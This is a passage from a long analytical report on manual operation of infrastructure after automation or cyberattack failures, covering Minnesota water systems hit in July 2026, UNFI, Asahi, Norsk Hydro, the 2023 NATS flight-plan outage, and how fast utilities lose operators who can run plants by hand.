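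Routine records would be better evidence than either kind of report. Distribution companies already log when they lose contact with a substation, when a crew arrives and when the breaker closes. Regulators could collect those times for every loss of remote control over several years, including the uneventful ones, and see whether crews are getting slower as visits become rarer.

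## Reports from water plants run by hand

A waterworks that loses SCADA still has its pipes, pumps and tanks, but staff can't monitor or control them from a desk. They have to go to the equipment, as the Ukrainian crews went to their substations.

Operators read the gauges at each tank and pumping station, write the figures down and phone or radio them in. They run each pump from the switch on its own panel, which usually has three positions: "off", "auto" (the PLC controls when the pump runs) and "hand" (the motor runs until somebody stops it). On most panels the hand position bypasses the PLC, so it still works after an intruder has taken over the PLC.

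In an invented town, 1,700 people use 400 litres each a day, or about 28 cubic metres an hour in total. The well pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and the tower holds 300 cubic metres. If an operator starts the pump when the tower is a third full and stops it when the tower is full, the tower takes a little over six hours to fill and seven to drain again. The operator therefore makes three or four trips a day. At breakfast, demand may double, and the pump can then barely keep the tower's level from falling.

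The operator has to match the chlorine feed to the water flow. Dosing 60 cubic metres of water an hour at 2 milligrams per litre takes 120 grams of chlorine an hour, which is about a litre of strong bleach solution. The operator sets the dosing pump to a litre an hour and checks the result at a tap with a test kit. If a colleague starts a second well pump without telling the operator, the dose falls by half, which a PLC would have corrected within seconds.

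Sewage leaves operators less time to act than drinking water does. At a lift station, waste water collects in an underground chamber until a pump raises it to a higher sewer. With the pump off, a chamber with room for 10 cubic metres overflows after half an hour if 20 cubic metres arrive every hour. Crews can't visit a dozen such stations every half hour, so they depend on float switches, which start the pump when the level rises and need no PLC. Even a utility running by hand therefore tends to keep some simple automation.

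### The attacks of late July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers disrupted the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to the state IT agency's announcement in Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*. Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes the method. The attackers reached PLCs that utilities had left open to the internet, then changed the PLCs' network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it.

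By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives CISA's later count of more than 100 exposed systems in at least 12 states. One utility may have several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be lower. But CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* points out that no federal rule makes utilities report an attack, so the true number may be higher.

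The outcomes in the table come mainly from the utilities' own statements, as reported in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), by Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, and in WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. The City of Maple Plain (2026) published its own account.

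| System | What stopped | Service to customers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota (1,700 people) | Well and treatment plant | Water from the tower only; residents asked to use less for a few hours | Plant back the same day |
| Plymouth, Minnesota (about 80,000) | Mobile-phone links to two towers and several lift stations | Uninterrupted | Links back by the afternoon of 28 July |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Uninterrupted | Local emergency ended on 29 July |
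| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Some automated controls | Uninterrupted | Staff still restoring automation on the evening of 27 July |
| Clayton County, Georgia (over 250,000) | Pumping | Low pressure or no water for some; boil-water notice | Pressure back in about three hours; notice lifted next day |

Reports differ on how long the Braham outage lasted. Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026) gives less than two hours, and IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* gives about 90 minutes. Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, reports that the water was back by Monday night. The shorter figures may measure the time to repair the plant, while Carlson's may refer to the return to normal use. The shorter figures probably also start when an operator found the fault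 on Monday morning, and the well may have stopped some hours earlier. WaterWorld dates the outage to 13 July, which doesn't fit the state's dates.

Besides its staff, Braham had a water tower that kept water flowing while they looked for the cause. It also helped that the attackers had only shut off the well and couldn't change the chemical feed rates, which the city administrator says has to be done inside the plant.

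In Clayton County a pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and crews restored the pressure by about 4 a.m. Even brief low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. A laboratory needs about a day to test for bacteria, so customers had to boil their water for much longer than the pumps were down. The authority announced only on 3 August that an attack might have caused the failure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026) quotes its statement that the disruption lasted a few hours.

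Elsewhere in Georgia, the Coweta County water authority lost contact with its PLCs and shut down its automated system as a precaution, WSB-TV reports. Nine systems in Michigan were attacked but maintained service, according to WaterWorld.

In August CISA reported no significant disruption from the July attacks. Its 30 July alert, CISA (2026), had mentioned boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and the FBI had received reports of flooding and lost pressure. CISA was presumably judging the effect on the country as a whole, not on individual households, such as those in Clayton County that had no water.

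The 30 affected systems in Minnesota are weaker evidence for manual skill than their number suggests. The state counted a system as affected if investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service suffered. It classifies most of the names as nonpublic, and journalists have identified only about five. The FBI and EPA say that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation and partly on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it. Some of the 30 may therefore have lost no function that staff needed to perform by hand.

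### What staff meant by "manual"

On 4 August, eight days after the attack, Braham was still running its plant manually and off the internet, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor said nobody could change the treatment without being inside the plant. Braham's public works department has two people.

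Two people working 40 hours each can cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week. So the plant must have run unattended more than half the time, either on its own controllers or on fixed settings that somebody checked now and then. In Braham, "manually" apparently meant on site instead of remotely. That is a sensible degraded mode, but it doesn't show that two people could run the plant if every controller failed.

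Ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays, disabled the SCADA system of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, on 14 March 2026. National Law Review reports that operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while they removed the infected software, and that the city needed more than two weeks to bring up a new server. Water supply and quality held up for about 80,000 users. Ransomware usually attacks ordinary computers rather than PLCs, so the local controllers were probably still running the pumps while staff monitored the plant. A plant can usually find people to cover 16 hours, which is two ordinary shifts.

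The best indication of the staff needed to run a plant by hand for longer comes from Concord, New Hampshire. Jackson Keane, who runs the city's water treatment, told New Hampshire Bulletin (*Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers*) that remote and automated operation lets the plant run with less than half the staff it would need offline. A similar plant with eight operators would need at least nine more, who would have to know the plant and, in many places, hold a licence.

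Keane's figure is one manager's estimate, with no published staffing plan behind it. "Offline" may mean cut off from the internet with the PLCs still working, in which case running from switches and handwheels would take even more people. Keane thinks utilities may eventually have to disconnect completely, at what he calls a huge cost.

Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin (2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*) that he had deliberately kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. His staff go to the equipment every day anyway, so they would lose much less in a cyberattack.

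### From hours to weeks

A good first day of manual operation shows that the hand switches work and that somebody on shift knows where they are, but it is a weak guide to the fourth week. On the first day the tower is full, the chemical tanks have stock and people will stay late. Later, someone falls ill, supplies have to be delivered, instruments need recalibrating, and postponed repairs begin to matter. CISA's advice to prepare for weeks of isolation concerns that later period, which the July attacks tested in very few places.

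Braham's water source and the season also made manual operation easier. Braham draws on wells, and groundwater changes slowly, so the right chemical dose would probably stay the same for days. A plant on a river may need a new dose within hours of a storm. Driving round the towers is also much easier in July than in a Minnesota January.

The intruders also did fairly simple damage. McLaughlin describes targets with no extra protection and, in some cases, factory passwords. Once staff took a PLC out of the loop, they could mostly trust their gauges. But at least one organisation told the FBI it had found altered ladder logic at several sites. At those sites, someone has to compare the program in each controller with a clean copy while others keep the water flowing.

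The attacks were a correlated failure, but they affected only a small share of systems. McLaughlin puts the number of US water and wastewater systems at more than 150,000, so by CISA's count fewer than one in a thousand were exposed. Most of the affected towns' neighbours had staff to lend, and few of the towns seem to have needed them. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups from outside contractors, which let attackers reuse a successful method on one customer after another.

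Even so, Braham's eight days suggest that a small town with a well, a tower and working local controls can manage without remote access for a good while, if its staff are willing to do the driving. None of these towns is an example of running fully by hand for weeks.

### Why water is easier than power, and where that ends

John Boisvert, who heads Pennichuck Water in Nashua, New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that water treatment is "hydraulics and chemistry at its heart". Internet connections came later, and plants can run without them. Water systems also give operators more time than power grids do. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, and in the restart example the frequency reached its lowest point four seconds after a breaker closed, while the invented town's water tower gives an operator about seven hours. Neighbouring waterworks don't have to be synchronised,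 and a pump that stops for ten minutes usually leaves pressure in the pipes.

All this assumes that the pumps have electricity, and the amount of water storage varies. Pressure can fall within minutes of a failure where pumps feed the mains directly or where a district is too high for the nearest tank to supply.

Long pipes punish haste. When moving water stops abruptly, the pressure jumps by the density of the water times the speed of the pressure wave times the change in flow speed. For water moving at 1 metre per second in a steel main, that is

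1,000 × 1,200 × 1 = 1.2 million pascals, or about 12 bar,

on top of the 4 or 5 bar at which a town main normally runs. Control systems avoid this by slowing pumps and valves gradually. A tired operator who shuts a fast-closing valve may burst the main. Joshua Corman, who runs a non-profit that helps utilities prepare for attacks, recommends mechanical valves that limit pressure changes and local timers that stop anyone switching equipment on and off rapidly. He has hackers in mind, but the same devices would protect a pipe from its own crew.

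Membrane plants are much harder to run by hand than conventional ones. In ultrafiltration, pumps push water through bundles of hollow fibres whose pores hold back bacteria. The fibres clog quickly, so each rack typically needs a short backwash about every 40 minutes, with several valves moving in the right order within a minute or so. A plant with ten racks therefore does about 360 backwashes a day. A conventional plant with six sand filters, each washed every second day, does three, which a crew can manage by hand.

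Desalination by reverse osmosis leaves even less room. Salt water resists giving up its fresh water with a force called osmotic pressure, about 27 bar for seawater, and the pumps have to exceed it. As fresh water passes through the membrane, the brine left behind gets saltier and its osmotic pressure rises, roughly as

brine pressure = 27 ÷ (1 − share of the water recovered).

| Share recovered | Osmotic pressure of the brine |
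|---|---|
| 40% | 45 bar |
| 45% | 49 bar |
| 50% | 54 bar |
| 55% | 60 bar |

Suppose the pumps deliver 60 bar and the plant aims to recover 45% of its feed water as fresh water. The operator sets that share with a valve on the brine outlet. Closing it too far brings the brine's osmotic pressure close to the pump pressure, so the last membranes almost stop producing and minerals may crust onto them. During startup, trapped air or a sudden rise in pressure can also damage the membranes, and a high-pressure pump that runs short of water can be wrecked before anyone can switch it off.

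Minnesota officials described attacks on wells, pumps, towers and lift stations, so the July record isn't evidence about desalination plants. A city that relies on desalinated water would do better to plan to stop the plant safely, draw on storage or another source, and restart the plant with a separate standby controller than to count on a crew to run it by hand.

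## Reports from food supply, factories and air traffic control

Moving food by hand is simpler than running a desalination plant by hand, because a pallet of beans can wait while somebody decides where to send it. The difficulty is the number of decisions. A large supermarket chain stocks tens of thousands of products, and every day someone or something must decide how many of each to send to every shop. In 2025 attackers disabled the computers that do this at several food companies, and staff had to take over.

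### The automated steps from farm to shop

| Stage | Automated step | What people do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milking | A robot arm finds the cow's teats with a laser or camera and attaches the milking cups | Attach the cups of an ordinary milking machine or, without power, milk by hand |
| Fields | Satellite guidance steers the tractor and adjusts the seed and fertiliser | Steer by eye and set the rates beforehand |
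| Processing | A controller holds flowing milk at 72°C for 15 seconds and sends back any that is too cool | Heat the milk in a vat, at about 63°C for half an hour |
| Warehouse | Software records where each pallet is and directs workers or cranes to it | Search the aisles with a printed list |
| Ordering | Software works out a shop's order from its sales and sends it | Count the shelves, then phone or fax the order |
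| Payment | A card terminal asks the bank to approve the sale | Take cash, or store card payments to send later |

Most of this is conventional automation, with machine learning mainly in camera-guided milking and forecasts of demand.

When farm automation fails, milking is the most urgent job to restore. One robot serves about 60 cows. Milking them by hand, at ten minutes a cow twice a day, would take 20 hours a day, and unmilked cows are soon in pain and prone to infection. One person with an ordinary milking machine and a generator could do the job in a few hours. A farm that has kept its old machine can therefore manage without the robot, but being left without any electricity is an emergency. Fieldwork can usually wait, though not for long at planting time. Some American farmers had to stop planting in May 2024, when a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals their tractors use for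 steering.

Warehouses can stop even when all their machinery works. In many automated warehouses, cranes put each pallet wherever there is space, and only the database records where it is. Without the database, staff may have no practical way to find a particular food item.

### Orders by phone, fax and paper

United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, discovered intruders on 5 June 2025 and took some of its systems offline. Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reports that the company switched to processing orders manually. An Associated Press photograph published by Fortune (2025) shows empty shelves at a Whole Foods shop in New York five days later. Electronic ordering and invoicing were back after about three weeks, according to Digitpatrox's *Whole Foods supplier UNFI restores core systems after cyberattack* (2025).

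The company hasn't published the share of its normal volume that staff handled by hand, but its accounts allow an estimate. Insurance Journal (2025) reports expected annual sales of about $31.7 billion, or about $610 million a week, and lost sales of $350 to $400 million. If all the loss fell within the three weeks, the company kept about four-fifths of its sales on average, though the first days must have been much worse.

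Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) puts the attack's pre-tax cost at $65 to $75 million. Extra labour, spoiled food and inefficient manual work made up $20 million of that, or about 1.4 cents for every dollar of goods sold during the outage. Food wholesalers often earn no more than that on a dollar of sales, so a company could maintain most of its volume by hand and still make no profit. SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack* (2025) reports that UNFI expected insurance to cover most of the loss.

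In Britain, cyberattacks in spring 2025 left some Co-op grocery shops with empty shelves. Marks & Spencer, which sells food and clothing, took no orders through its website for more than six weeks. The website had no manual substitute, so online customers had to go to a shop or buy elsewhere. Marks & Spencer expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and savings, and the Co-op later put its lost sales at £206 million. Neither retailer has published how much work its staff did by hand.

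After a cyberattack, staff at the Japanese brewer Asahi took orders in person, by phone and by fax for two months. They found on the morning of 29 September 2025 that attackers had encrypted files, and four hours later the company cut its network connections to limit the damage, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026). Its factories restarted after about a week, but electronic ordering didn't return until 2 and 3 December, according to Just Food (2025).

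| Asahi's sales in Japan, compared with a year earlier | October 2025 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer | over 90% | low 80s |
| Soft drinks | about 60% | about 70% |
| Food | a little over 70% | about 90% |

These figures come from Just Drinks' *Asahi reports double digit sales declines after cyberattack* (2025), a later report by Just Drinks (2026), and Jiji Press' *Asahi Breweries Sales Down 10 Pct after Cyberattack* (2025). They seem to contradict The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025), which quotes a spokesperson saying that shipments were at 10% of normal. A likely explanation, given by Just Drinks, is that the brewer was shipping about 10% of its product lines, having concentrated on its best sellers, above all Super Dry.

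That choice explains how the brewer could sell so much beer through faxed orders. If a clerk needs two minutes to process each line of an order, an order for ten products takes 20 minutes, while an order for the same number of crates of a single beer takes two. The soft drinks business recovered more slowly, which Jiji Press attributes to its having several major products where the brewer had one.

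October's beer sales overstate what staff could sustain. In November they fell to the upper 70s as a percentage of normal, partly because customers had rushed to stock up when shipments resumed. The company was also restricting gift packs before the year-end season. Judging by the figure for the whole quarter, December sales were still only around four-fifths of normal, even though electronic ordering had returned. Shipments of all goods resumed only by April 2026, and the failure cost nearly 40 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi Group’s Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* (2026).

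Japanese beer drinkers could switch from Asahi to other brands. Claims Journal's *Asahi's Cyber Woes See Rivals Tap Further into Japan Beer Market* (2025) reports that in October, Kirin's sales rose by as much as 19% and Sapporo's by 13%. If one failure had stopped ordering at all the brewers, rivals couldn't have filled the gap.

### Norsk Hydro's plants on paper

Ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, one of the world's largest aluminium producers, on 19 March 2019. The company published each division's output while staff worked around the damage. The table is based on Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* and *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019).

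| Division | After two days | After nine days |
|---|---|---|
| Energy; bauxite and alumina | – | Normal |
| Primary metal (smelters) | Running, partly by hand | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | – | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extrusion and precision tubing | 50% for the whole Extruded Solutions division | 80–85% |
| Building Systems (part of Extruded Solutions) | Stopped; restarted after a week | 40–50% |

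A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can keep using the settings they have. An extrusion press pushes hot aluminium through a shaped steel die, and each order may need its own die, temperature, speed and cutting length. Building Systems supplies parts for windows, doors and façades in still more varieties. The divisions that need less information per tonne of product generally recovered sooner, but the company doesn't give this as the reason, and the attack may also have damaged some divisions' computers more than others.

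Workers at the affected plants ran their machines from printed orders and paper instructions. The BBC reported in 2019 that long-retired workers came back to some plants to show colleagues the older methods. It didn't report how many came, or whether any plant would have stayed shut without them. The story suggests that, as in Ukraine, people who knew the older methods could still be found.

Hydro estimated the cost at 550 to 650 million Norwegian kroner (up to about 75 million dollars) for the first half of 2019, with most of the loss in Extruded Solutions. The case provides little evidence about running without any computer control, because electricity, furnaces and presses were available throughout, and Hydro describes the methods in its other divisions as "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The output figures also come from Hydro, which published them while trying to reassure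 customers.

### Flight plans typed by hand

Manual work can be measured most clearly in air traffic control, because flight plans are a standard unit and controllers know how many they can process in an hour. An airliner in controlled airspace needs a plan that gives its type, speed and route. NATS, the company that controls most traffic over Britain, receives these plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body. A program extracts the British part of each route for the controllers' screens.

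The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which the program received at 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. The program searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and chose DVL. On this route the code could stand for Deauville in France, but in the airline's original plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave Britain before it arrived, and the program shut down to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup could have taken over after a power cut or a disk failure, but it ran the same software, so it processed the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

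Staff at the control centre in Swanwick then typed flight plans in by hand at seven terminals. Together they could process about 60 an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. The program processed 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak, so the manual rate was 7 to 9% of that. The other control centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff weren't trained to enter full plans.

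NATS had the next four hours of flight plans stored, but they went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height and route. Staff therefore mostly typed in updates for flights already in the air. So that staff could keep up with the updates, NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last limits ended at 18:03.

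Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, while 5,500 operated, according to NATS (2023). Many of the 5,500 flew before the limits began or after they ended, and staff also found 365 that they could safely exempt, so the total overstates how much traffic manual processing supported. The disruption affected over 700,000 passengers and cost £75 to £100 million in total. Investigators found no safety incident caused by the disruption. Controllers were working in a degraded mode, without one program but with their radar and radios.

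The rate was low because NATS kept only as many terminals and trained people as it needed to correct the few plans that the program rejects each day. Fading skill, the main worry about airline pilots, doesn't explain it, since staff at Swanwick make these corrections as part of their ordinary work, and until 2004 NATS processed plans mostly by hand. NATS estimates that reaching 80% of the automatic rate by hand during the seven busiest months would take about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year. The estimate looks reasonable, because typing 640 plans an hour would take about 75 people at once, and 200 people working 40 hours a week could fill 75 desks for about 15 hours a day. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce more errors. The review panel accepted that manual entry on this scale wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

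NATS engineers lacked the knowledge to diagnose the failure. Whenever they reconnected the program, a message system resent the same faulty plan and the program shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody asked the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer's engineers then found the solution within about 30 minutes because they understood how the two systems worked together, which NATS had not clearly documented. The panel adds that by 2030 the people who know how to maintain these ageing systems will have retired.

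NATS also publishes a routine record of fallback use, which is missing for blackouts and cyberattacks. Between January and October 2023, about 91% of the engineering events that called for fallback procedures were planned, and 8.3% were technical incidents. Only two events delayed flights. One was a network failure in June that forced staff to coordinate with outside centres manually and caused 12,395 minutes of delay. Short, limited fallback evidently works most of the time without passengers noticing.

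### How much people handled by hand

| Case | Share of normal volume | How long |
|---|---|---|
| British flight plans | 7–9% of plans per hour | 6 hours |
| Norsk Hydro, smelting and rolling | About 100% of output | Over a week |
| Norsk Hydro, extrusion and tubing | 80–85% of output after nine days | Several weeks |
| Norsk Hydro, Building Systems | 0% for a week, then 40–50% | Several weeks |
| United Natural Foods | About 80% of sales (estimated) | 3 weeks |
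| Asahi, beer | Over 90% of sales in October, upper 70s in November | 2 months |
| Asahi, soft drinks | About 60% of sales in October | 2 months |

The percentages measure different things. The flight-plan figure is the most that staff could type in an hour, while the sales figure also includes goods from stock and orders that customers had postponed. But a tenfold gap is too large for this difference alone to explain.

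Part of the reason is that a faxed order for a lorryload of Super Dry takes no longer to write down than an order for one crate, but every flight needs its own plan. The companies could also drop products, ship late and call in people from other departments, and they had time to get organised. Hydro's extrusion plants went from half of normal output to more than four-fifths in a week. At Swanwick the failure was over in six hours, and few other employees could have helped even if there had been more terminals.

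This suggests that any operator could work out in advance how many separate entries or decisions an hour of normal work needs, and how many the trained staff can make. A small town's well and tower need only a few entries or decisions a day.

In all these cases, people lost business software but kept their electricity and telephones. It would have been much worse to lose every computer, including the machine controllers, and probably easier to lose only AI, because warehouse staff without demand forecasts would still know what stock they had and where it was.

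### If industry failed everywhere

No company has experienced a worldwide shortage of electricity, fuel and fertiliser, so researchers have to rely on models to estimate the effects. Several of them work with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), some of whom have links to ALLFED, estimate how such a shortage would affect maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They suppose that a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a pandemic or a cyberattack severely damages power grids worldwide.

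| Phase | Assumption | Fall in yield, depending on the crop |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Farmers ration the remaining fertiliser, pesticide and fuel | 15–37% |
| Later | Those stocks are gone | 35–48% |

Their statistical model relates current yields in different places to the use of industrial inputs such as fertiliser, then estimates yields without those inputs. In the model, yields fall by up to 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia. Most African countries lose less because their farmers now use fewer of these inputs.

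The method probably understates the early losses in rich countries. Farmers who get fair yields with little fertiliser or machinery today have suitable tools and seeds, often draught animals, and years of practice. A wheat farmer in Kansas who suddenly lost his fuel would have none of these. Yield is also measured per hectare, so it leaves out land that nobody manages to plant or harvest. A good mower with a scythe cuts about 0.4 hectares a day and a combine harvester perhaps 30, so one combine replaces about 75 mowers, plus the people needed to bind and thresh the grain. Over several years, though, people could move to farming areas, keep more animals and plant more beans, which need little nitrogen fertiliser.

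Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly, and that most of the rest goes to animals. If the harvest fell by 40%, people could still get roughly as many calories from crops as they do now by eating the animals' share, though they would lose most of their meat and milk. But grain would have to be moved from places with a surplus to places without one, and the same catastrophe would have taken away the fuel for the lorries and ships.

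## Estimates of how fast a society would lose the ability

Nobody has measured how quickly a whole society loses the ability to run its infrastructure by hand. Any estimate has to start from the parts of that ability, which are lost at different speeds. A plant needs all of them at once, so it can no longer be run by hand once the first is lost.

| Part | When a plant loses it | Time to restore it |
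|---|---|---|
| Enough people | The day the utility cuts posts | Days for untrained helpers, years for qualified operators |
| Each operator's practised skill | Within months of the last practice | Hours to weeks, with somebody to teach |
| People who have ever run the plant by hand | Over a career, as they leave | Years, once the last has gone |
| Equipment that people can work by hand | At the refurbishment that leaves it out | Until the next refurbishment, or an emergency refit |
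| Written know-how | When nobody updates it or can find it | Weeks for each question |
| Suppliers of parts | When a firm drops the product | Months to years |

Several of these times are guesses, especially those for equipment and suppliers; there are better figures for people. Suppose plants refurbish every 20 years at staggered dates. If every refurbishment leaves out the hand switches, a country loses them at 5% of its plants each year and has none left after 20 years. If only one refurbishment in four leaves them out, three-quarters of the plants still have them after 20 years.

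### People who have run the plant by hand

Suppose a utility automates its plant, 7% of its operators leave each year, and their replacements never run the plant by hand. After t years, the share of operators who have run it by hand is 0.93 to the power t, or 48% after 10 years, 23% after 20 and 11% after 30.

The 7% is only an illustration, and it's hard to replace with a measured rate because national reports mostly count operators who could retire, not operators who leave. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) says that a third of American water operators will be eligible to retire within ten years. Tempest's *The retiring operator taking the plant with him* cites a 2025 American Water Works Association survey in which 21% of utility employees could retire within five years. If everyone retired as soon as they were eligible and nobody left for another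 reason, utilities would lose 4.0% of their people a year by the EPA figure and 4.6% by the survey figure.

A projection of job openings is closer to real turnover. US Water Alliance's *Toward a Strong and Equitable Water Workforce* (2024) cites a 2018 Brookings Institution estimate that utilities must fill 9,200 water treatment operator jobs a year. Roughly 120,000 people work as water and wastewater operators, according to federal statistics, so utilities would have to replace about 7.7% of them each year.

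| Yearly loss | Basis | Ever ran it by hand, after 10 years | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | A third retire within ten years | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 4.6% | 21% retire within five years | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| 7% | Illustration | 48% | 23% | 11% |
| 7.7% | 9,200 openings a year | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 10% | One utility's ceiling | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The last row comes from South Platte Renew, a waste-water system in Colorado. EPA presents the system's turnover of under 10% as a success, so some other utilities presumably lose staff faster.

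The 7.7% is probably the best single figure because it includes people who resign, but it is a pre-pandemic projection divided by a rounded count of operators. It also leaves out operators who move from one plant to another. These moves don't shrink the national workforce, but the first plant loses what the operators knew about it. Water Online's *EPA Report Warns Of Critical 'Labor Shortage And Longterm Staffing Risks'* (2026) says that up to half the workforce may retire by 2035, which would be about 7% a year from retirement alone. The article's figures need care, though, because it puts the average New England operator at 50, seven years above the national average, while EPA gives a national median of 48 for the water workforce. The article may be comparing operators with all American workers.

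The retirement wave may also be smaller than feared, since people who can retire often keep working. Smart Cities Dive reports that the ageing workforce fell from third place among the industry's concerns in 2023 to ninth in the water association's latest annual survey. Pay is another reason water utilities struggle to replace people. EPA puts median pay at $25.98 an hour in water and sewage, compared with $47.88 in electric power.

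The formula gives every operator the same chance of leaving, but the operators who ran a plant before its automation are the oldest on the staff. If they are the third who can retire within ten years, all of them may be gone by then, whereas the formula would have nearly half of them still at work. The loss could also be smaller than the formula predicts, because some newcomers do learn to run the plant by hand. If one in five gets real practice, the share of operators with the skill falls towards 20% instead of zero, and is still 27% after 30 years.

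All these shares count anyone who once ran the plant by hand, however long ago. In laboratory studies, unused skills fade within months, though they probably fade more slowly in experienced operators. A share of 45% after ten years is therefore an upper limit on how many could do the job well at short notice.

### Which shortage comes first

The manager at Concord, New Hampshire, estimated that his plant runs with less than half the staff it would need offline. Two hypothetical plants each had 17 operators when they automated, all of whom could run the plant by hand. One keeps 17 posts and the other cuts them to eight. Both lose 7.7% of their operators a year, and no replacement learns the manual work.

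| Years since automation | Operators who ran it by hand, 17 posts | Operators who ran it by hand, 8 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

With a little over four people for each round-the-clock post, the plant with 17 posts can have someone who has run it by hand on every shift for about 17 years, and the plant with eight posts can do so for about eight years. Cutting posts leaves fewer people available when the plant must be run by hand and shortens the time that the old skill survives.

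At the smaller plant, the shortage of people becomes a problem before any loss of skill. Eight operators can't do the work of 17 even in the week after the cut, when they all still know how. Vacancies widen the gap, because at the survey average of 9%, only about seven of the eight posts are filled.

It is also the easiest shortage to relieve. A road crew can read gauges and turn valves if somebody who knows the plant tells them what to do, so eight veterans with nine helpers might manage for some weeks, though nine helpers alone probably couldn't. The loss of experienced people comes later and takes much longer to reverse. Karl (2026), in *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, recalls a utility president saying that a new operator took about five years to meet his organisation's experience requirements.

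If Concord's estimate held nationwide, the country would need twice as many operators. Utilities would have to hire another 120,000 people, equal to 13 years of normal hiring, while still replacing those who leave. The figure shows only the scale, but a country couldn't hire enough operators during a widespread loss of automation to make up for it.

The EPA says very small utilities often have a single operator, who must be available every day. Such a town would lose its know-how all at once when that operator left. If 7.7% of operators left each year, 55% of single-operator towns would have lost their original operator after ten years. The national average would be the same as if every town declined gradually, but some towns could cope and others couldn't.

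### What the operators never wrote down

Procedures can replace part of the knowledge lost when an operator retires. According to EPA, each system has its own water source, treatment that source needs, equipment quirks and seasonal water problems. New operators usually learn these by working alongside their predecessors, which they can't do when the post is empty for months in between.

Karl describes how long it can take to recover one such detail. In 2003, less than six months into his first operating job, he found a water tank overflowing at night because a level sensor had drifted and the pumps never shut off. To set a safe cutoff, he needed to know how low the tank could go and still provide enough pressure and water for firefighting. The construction documents didn't explain the operating levels, and the people who had chosen them had left. Engineers took more than six weeks to work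 out the reasoning behind that number.

In another of his cases, a gate failed at a waste-water plant, and the operator on shift couldn't stop sewage from reaching the ocean. The plant had working backup hydraulic controls and a written procedure for them, but the operator didn't use them. A more experienced colleague arrived, asked about the backup controls and closed the gate with them.

Karl runs a company that sells software for preserving this kind of knowledge, so he has a reason to choose alarming stories, and his come from a career in the industry, not a survey. He cites a figure from APQC, a benchmarking organisation, that only 8% of organisations across all industries consistently record what departing retirees know. Whatever the true share for waterworks, a utility can easily test its own records by asking a recent recruit to find the procedure for a failed gate and carry it out.

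### How long others took to relearn

Economists call a firm or institution's loss of know-how organisational forgetting, and it has been measured most carefully in aircraft production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Workers needed about a sixth as many hours for the 112th aircraft as for the first. The hours then began to rise again, which the usual theory of learning by repetition can't explain. Output had swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and Lockheed had laid off workers and later had to train new ones.

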